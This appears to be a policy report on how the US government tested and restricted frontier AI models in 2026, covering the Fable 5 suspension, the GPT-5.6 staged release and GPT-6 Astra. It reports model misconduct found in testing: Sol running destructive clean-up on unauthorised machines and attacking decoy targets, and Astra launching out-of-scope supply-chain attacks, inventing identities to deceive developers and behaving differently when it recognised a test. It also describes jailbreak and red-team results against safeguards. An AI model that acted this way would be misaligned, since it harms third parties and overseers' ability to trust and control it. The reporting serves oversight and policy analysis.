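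Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that it expressly disclaims any restriction on open models once they have been released. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, because it depends on developers' cooperation. That explains why the framework cannot cover Moonshot, but an American company could cooperate before publishing weights, when testing matters most.

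The White House had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system. It appears to have still been unpublished in early December.

### The case against a secret process, and the government's reply

Few of the critics object to testing itself. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable for models with advanced cyber abilities, and that some technical details should stay classified. She objects that developers cannot predict whether a model will be covered, how long a review will last or what will happen if it overruns. She proposes a published screening threshold, a maximum period and release by default when time runs out, which amounts to deemed clearance. Officials who wanted to hold a model longer would have to name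 the law that allowed it and give their reasons in writing.

She compares this with export controls on encryption and computer hardware, for which the government published limits such as key lengths while keeping its own methods secret. The comparison works well for deadlines and appeals, which reveal nothing about how the NSA tests a model, but less well for the threshold. A key length is a single number, whereas a useful description of a model's hacking ability might reveal a good deal about the tests to developers or foreign governments. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or broad capabilities, with the detailed benchmarks kept secret.

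Others worry about how much discretion the order leaves to officials. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Sacks had given a similar warning in May.

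Events in June partly supported both men's views. Weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. A company can legally refuse such a request, but De Mooy suspects that developers comply because they expect refusing to hurt them more than complying. The clause against licensing does not protect them from such pressure, because officials who only ask for a delay are not claiming the power to require one.

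Large firms may also gain a commercial advantage. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. A company that knows the rules can plan its launch around them and may be able to tell customers that its model has passed a government review. Nolan notes that excluding open models could instead help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer hurdles. Which effect is larger will depend on whether buyers come to expect the review.

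Allied governments do not know how the framework will treat them either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner". If the framework treated UK AISI as a partner, the institute would have to wait until the American window had closed, which it did not have to do with Mythos Preview. If it did not, a developer might hesitate to share the model at all. Anthropic had already told Brussels that it needed American permission to share Mythos.

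The administration has said little in reply. A White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that the framework was complete by the deadline and that officials were talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three that had commented on a draft. This partly answers the complaint about access for smaller firms, but it does not explain the secrecy. Officials could argue that a voluntary arrangement binds only the companies that have seen it, but that defence is weaker where the arrangement also determines which hospitals, banks and governments get a model early, because those institutions are affected without having agreed to it.

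### The White House Accord

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement with Trump, the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The accord is also voluntary, but it covers how companies supervise their models and does not address when they release them.

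On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the agreement (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports Semafor's judgement that the meeting added weight to the agreement, though it remained nonbinding.

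| | Executive Order 14409 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Federal officials | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| What they examine | A model's cyber abilities | The company's controls and the safety of its models |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No period tied to a release |
| Government access to the model | Yes, if the developer agrees | Not among the December milestones |

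The accord could help with weaknesses in a company's internal controls, which the order's window largely misses. An auditor who monitors those controls might notice a weakness like the one behind the Hugging Face attack long before the company submits a model for review. But the company hires the auditor, and the December milestones do not require anyone to report a bad result to the government or postpone a launch. If the auditor found on 1 June that Heron's sandbox was insecure, the partners could still receive the model on 28 June.

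The White House task force that oversees this work may yet propose something broader. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle advanced AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cyber security, biosecurity, and the control of models. The last two subjects are outside the order's benchmark.

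## Claude Fable 5: a model suspended three days after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a US government order had taken a frontier model away from the general public. Public access resumed on 1 July, with an additional filter.

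### From release to return

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked risky work in cyber security and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model available to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

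Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

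At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from accessing either model, with immediate effect. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its older models available.

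On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What testers had found before the launch

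Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities at once. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that some of them had found narrower jailbreaks.

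| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about attacks, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Public bug bounty | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simpler task |
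| Trajectory Labs | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser and did some simpler tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5 percent of tasks |

The unnamed partner and UK AISI reached very different results on similar questions. The partner used jailbreaks that were already public, which Anthropic could have prepared for, while UK AISI developed its own and bypassed the safeguards within hours. The bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find, were also a weaker test than a real attack would be, because participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after the model blocked them.

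UK AISI said its results were interim and came from a "compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic launched the model. The institute had not yet got the model to carry out a long attack reliably from start to finish, but was working on changes that might achieve this. Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that testers could get past parts of its safeguards, and disclosed this the same day. It argued that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, and that its monitoring would catch serious misuse.

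Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. Programmers make such requests every day. Most of the testers before launch had worked on plainly offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system, because Anthropic most wanted to block those. None of the testers reported Amazon's method, probably because of this focus, the short time they had, and their small number compared with the people who could try the model once it was public.

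It is unclear how much American officials had learned before the launch. In the part of the system card about attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic names UK AISI and several firms but no American agency. The executive order's testing window did not yet exist because the agencies were still designing the framework.

### Export controls as a recall power

No federal statute lets American officials order an AI model off the market, a power the European Commission has under Article 93 of the AI Act. The Commerce Department instead relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. Companies also need a licence to release controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, because the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

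The bureau normally changes its rules after a period of public comment. It can act faster by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

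Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. The first concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from every country and identified no such use. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision fits better, but it still applies only to exports.

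The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as an export. A user in Paris sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can extract some of Fable 5's abilities by training its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the bureau does not treat supplying a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

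In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the authority at least plausible. The export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answers about cyber weapons. That argument would support blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking all foreign access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover such use. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

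The procedure gave Anthropic little to respond to. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and on the evening of the order Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Officials had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they would act, and they did not have to hear the company before the order took effect. The European Commission, by contrast, needs a prima facie breach even to impose interim measures.

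Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. The order did not bar American criminals from using Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Rozenshtein points out that restricting the company's foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers it needed to fix the flaw. Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 only with Lutnick's letter of 26 June.

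### The repair and the commitments

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour that Amazon had reported. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier has a success rate of over 99 percent against the specific technique in Amazon's report, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

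The rate does not measure how well the classifier would stop a different technique, or a persistent user of the same one. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred blocked requests from one account would give Anthropic many chances to detect the user through monitoring. The classifier therefore works best alongside monitoring for repeated attempts.

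According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's publications were halted that month, so the public has Anthropic's summary but not the methods, scores or length of the tests. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, that is hard to reconcile with the decision to suspend the model. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. In effect, officials had exercised a power to approve the model, four weeks after an executive order whose testing provisions disclaimed mandatory licensing.

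The stronger classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many questions that were probably innocent, to make sure they caught the dangerous ones. The new classifier flagged more routine coding and debugging, and within days users complained about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors over the following weeks.

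Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the models and their safeguards, with its own engineers to help them test.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will supply staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
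- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard of security and evaluation for the industry.

Under the first commitment, American testers could have found Amazon's method before the launch, if they had looked at ordinary code review as well as obvious attacks. But the commitment sets no number of days and does not require Anthropic to wait for the results. The published text also does not specify who decides whether a model advances the frontier enough to qualify.

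Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could learn the method. Officials could have applied such a scale in June. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first two measures. But Anthropic was helping to write the scale just after officials had suspended its model, and a government would want to set the threshold for intervention itself.

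### Whether the suspension was justified

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, publicly explained the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. If this account is right, Anthropic had more warning than the abrupt letter suggests, and a purely voluntary system had already failed.

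Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that the law worked as designed, letting officials stop a possible leak of dangerous abilities before settling the technical argument. Only Fable 5's safeguards separated the public from a much stronger model. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. UK AISI had shown that testers could extend a narrow jailbreak within days, so an official who learned of a new one on 11 June could reasonably fear that it would lead to more. Anthropic repaired the flaw and CAISI checked the repair in under three weeks.

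However, the method does not seem to have given anyone access to those stronger abilities. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but CyberScoop also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

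Security specialists made the same objection in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director on 14 June. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the group, which included executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* counted 54 signatories, and the number later passed 100. According to SC Media, the signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that checking code for weaknesses was not an offensive ability. They asked the government to lift the order and adopt an open, scientific process for judging such risks.

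Many signatories worked for companies that wanted to use these models, so they were not neutral. But they were right that suspending Fable 5 protected very little if an attacker could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, which no American order could withdraw. To justify the suspension, officials would have needed evidence that Amazon's method gave attackers more help than Kimi K2.7 did, and they published none. The order also covered Mythos 5, which lacked most of Fable 5's safeguards, so a way past those safeguards had little bearing on it. Mythos 5's partners lost two weeks in which they could have been repairing their software.

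The quick repair is therefore better evidence for post-market powers in general than for this use of them. Anthropic could take the model offline within hours because it ran on the company's own servers, and could train the classifier because its engineers had the details of the flaw. Neither of these conditions depended on a worldwide shutdown. The order may still have made Anthropic act faster, since Sacks says the company had refused to act when asked.

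Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon made the decision look more arbitrary. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Amazon's report was a real trigger, and these events do not prove that politics caused the suspension. But without a published standard, the government could not show that it would have treated another developer the same way.

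Customers also had to find every product that sent requests to the suspended models, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to prepare for similar orders against other developers. In Japan, Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare argued that the loss of trust among users worldwide would be hard to repair. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

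*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes the outcome to the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and the lack of proportionate remedies. Anthropic itself wants a statutory power to block unsafe releases. A narrower order in June could have required the company to send code-review requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. That would have inconvenienced programmers for two weeks while everyone else kept using Fable 5.

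## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: government testing during a staged release

Less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which had not yet launched. OpenAI first gave the model to about 20 organisations, and government staff kept testing it while those organisations used it. In September OpenAI also staged the release of a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, this time citing its own safety rules.

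### Thirteen days with about 20 customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer.

By Wednesday 24 June 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the same day because he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. On Thursday, Altman told staff in a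 memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

The preview began on Friday 26 June with three versions of the model, of which Sol was the most powerful. OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch soon, unless further testing raised concerns. METR (2026) published an outside evaluation of Sol, also on 26 June, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text.

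CAISI carried out the further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. A source confirmed the "green light" to Axios on Tuesday 7 July, and OpenAI announced the launch late that night. On 8 July, Holmberg (2026) also reported the clearance in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

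CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments in June, and it does not appear to have released what it found in those 13 days. The length of the preview is not good evidence of how much time CAISI needed, because OpenAI already expected two more weeks of testing by human experts when the preview began (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release, reports that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This comparison doesn't show whether the safeguards improved during the preview. OpenAI had already described the main protections, including refusal training, classifiers and reviews of suspicious accounts, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) on 26 June. OpenAI's judgement of the danger also stayed the same.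 It placed Sol below "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, because the model could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself.

OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could finish ordinary work when the safeguards interrupted them. At the general release, ChatGPT users could retry a blocked request on a less capable model, an option that may have come from preview customers' feedback.

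Some of Sol's weaknesses became clearer only after the launch. The system card did warn that Sol went beyond its user's intentions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, and when it could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later that month, OpenAI built a test based on the attack, with decoy targets. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of runs. Nobody could have used that test during the preview, because the attack had not yet happened.

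UK AISI reported a similar experience in its own cyber tests. Across 122 runs of one challenge with several models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Sol, with its classifiers off, took two of these actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17.

### Staged release as a middle form

A staged release falls between testing a model before anyone outside the developer receives it and inspecting it once it is on general sale. Selected customers use the model on their own code and data, which exposes faults that a laboratory test may miss. The developer can record their use and can still end their access. Withdrawing a model from 20 organisations also causes much less disruption than the worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 did.

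A small preview can easily miss rare problems. If a fault would affect one organisation in 100, a random sample of 20 customers would have about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one that encountered it. The 20 customers for GPT-5.6 were not a random sample, since officials had approved them, and they were unlikely to include criminals. Their experience could show how often the safeguards blocked honest work, but it revealed little about how well the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

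Unlike a test before any release, a staged release leaves no chance to act while only the company and the testers have the model. A malicious partner or a thief could use the model to write an attack on the first day, and closing the account would not recover the attack code. Staged release also works only if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Commercial pressure grows too, because a preview shows customers and rivals that the product is nearly ready.

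A law requiring this practice would have to specify who chooses the partners, how long the first stage lasts, and what happens if testers find a danger or run out of time. No published rule specified any of this for GPT-5.6. The executive order left these questions open because its testing period ends when the partners receive the model, and CAISI ran its last tests after that.

A law could let the sixty partners use Heron, the imagined model, from 28 June as planned and give the testing body until 28 July to report. The public launch could go ahead on 9 August unless the authority had ordered a delay by then and given its reasons. If the tests went well, they would not delay the developer. The law could also require the developer to report any changes to the model and any attempted misuse during the first stage.

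European and Californian law can already impose duties on a developer when it first supplies a model to a partner, but neither makes the general launch depend on what happens during the partner stage.

Under such a law, officials could limit the number of users, require the developer to verify their identities and keep logs, and let the company choose its customers instead of approving each one themselves. That would make it harder for a government to favour particular businesses.

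### OpenAI's objection, and whether it could have refused

When OpenAI launched the preview, it said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, companies, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits as a short-term step because it thought they were the best way to get to a wide release within weeks, while officials worked out a repeatable process.

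The point about defenders is somewhat persuasive for Sol, which OpenAI judged better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. Every week of restricted access also delayed repairs at organisations outside the preview. But OpenAI mainly objected to the government controlling who got the model and to having to negotiate each launch separately. It did not oppose staged release itself, since it wanted to use the preview to test its safeguards and later limited access to Astra.

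People disagreed about how voluntary the arrangement was. OpenAI described it as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. After Axios reported the green light, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. The official cited the executive order's clause against mandatory licensing.

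The official was probably right as a matter of law, because no known order or statute required OpenAI to wait. But Lutnick's department had just taken a competitor's model off the market, and Altman's memo described approval of individual customers. Techopedia says Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval, but it names no source. These events fit De Mooy's suspicion that companies comply because they expect refusing to hurt them more.

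Two critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab and the former White House adviser Dean Ball, described the result as licensing by the back door. Thierer made much the same criticism of the executive order's framework. The White House's denial made it harder for a company to object, because if officials had granted no permission, there was no decision for them to justify or for a court to review.

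### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

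OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level, where it had placed no earlier model. In supervised tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. The outside evidence was more mixed. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the security laboratory Irregular found Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but never broke into a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests are hard to compare because OpenAI had given Astra source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents for its own tests. By choosing the higher level, OpenAI committed itself to stronger safeguards.

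OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened those safeguards. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. According to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), the rollout began on 3 September with selected organisations.

This release limited both who could use the model and what they could do with it. The launch version would review code and repair flaws, but it refused to write a demonstration attack. OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A law could likewise allow a model's ordinary uses while testers studied its more dangerous ones. However, this separation depends entirely on the safeguards, because everyone uses the same underlying model.

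### What UK AISI found, and when the public learned of it

UK AISI tested Astra before its release and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which other models simulated the tools and the internet. Astra repeatedly tried supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on to reach the real target. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

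On 28 September, UK AISI published a comparison of Astra with earlier OpenAI models. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

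These results conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra was its best-behaved model. The company had reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's training may have suppressed a known kind of misconduct but left another in place. Alternatively, because UK AISI counted completed attacks, Astra may have scored higher because it was more skilled, even if it was no more inclined to attack. On 9 September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

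UK AISI also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. That possibility makes the results a weaker prediction of real attacks, but they are still relevant because other models have mistaken real systems for simulations before taking unauthorised action. Private testers had the same difficulty and very little time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, which showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

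OpenAI and UK AISI knew about the out-of-scope attacks before the launch. OpenAI included some of the institute's findings in its 3 September system card but left them out of the launch announcement. The public learned the rest of the findings over the next three months.

| UK AISI's finding on Astra | Published | Days after the rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it | 3 September | 0 |
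| Completed supply-chain attacks in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for Sol | 28 September | 25 |
| Took over a hardened simulated company network in all 11 completed runs; Sol always failed | 1 December | 89 |

It is unclear whether the institute had the figures published on 28 September or 1 December before Astra's launch. A configuration error in the network test let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute also tested a pre-release version of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed the same test, but it published that result about two weeks after the model's release. The British prime minister received the findings before the public did, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini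 beş saatte*.

Publishing later gives testers time to check their work and lets a developer fix weaknesses before attackers read about them. But a company deciding in early September whether to let Astra work on its software had OpenAI's favourable comparison with Sol but not yet the institute's unfavourable one.

UK AISI's results led to no known conditions on Astra's release. On 1 September, OpenAI had announced limits on cyber work and monitoring for unauthorised actions under its own framework, and the institute had no power to add to them. Those measures address the danger the institute found, since OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks. But the monitoring runs alongside the model's work, so a harmful action can happen before the system stops it. OpenAI also planned to relax some restrictions for defenders within weeks. A law on staged release could have required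 the company to show, each time before it relaxed restrictions, that Astra would stay within its assignment under the new settings.

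## Proposals for a binding test before release

By the time GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for a federal law on testing, and members of Congress had written three more. The plans differ on whether a launch must wait for a test and whether a bad result can block the launch. None had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

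### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is dated 2 June, the day President Trump signed his executive order. It proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would assess each model's abilities, safeguards and remaining risk, then recommend improvements. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response.

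CAISI would have a statutory deadline for its evaluation. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint does not specify how long CAISI would have or how much notice a developer must give. Later versions would need a new evaluation only if they crossed thresholds set by the law.

The duty applies to public release, so it apparently would not cover a partner phase like the one for Heron, the imagined model. Instead, private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine internal deployment. They would also measure "recursive self-improvement", meaning the use of AI to speed up AI development.

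OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, but the model might still count as unevaluated, so a developer that wanted government customers would have a reason to wait for the evaluation.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the "mandatory" test is close to advisory because CAISI could not withhold permission for a release. The test would amount to a government red team tied to a disclosure rule. She thinks disclosure and later liability would work for most purposes, but neither can undo a biological attack. The deadline rule also weakens the test most when CAISI has the most work. She suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or giving it a limited extension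 when it is late.

A single extension of, say, 15 days would meet much of this criticism and still leave a firm deadline. Even without an extension, the blueprint would improve on present practice by letting the public learn what government testers had found. It would also keep officials from choosing a model's customers, as they did with GPT-5.6.

### Anthropic's power to block

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, together with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, Amodei wanted to limit the government's power to cases involving biological weapons,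 cyber attacks, loss of control or automated research, with protection against political favouritism. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 without any such limits.

The framework is more tentative than the comparison with aviation suggests. It firmly recommends that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. It presents the power to block a release as one of several options and sets no period for testing beforehand. The evaluator would see unredacted reports and the company's most capable models, then publish a review. Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to do this work eventually.

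Under the main option, the agency could act if:

- a required report or evaluation was missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or evaluator found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. This wording gives the agency clearer power to block a developer's next model than to stop a dangerous model from being released in the first place. An airliner, by contrast, cannot carry passengers until the regulator has certified it.

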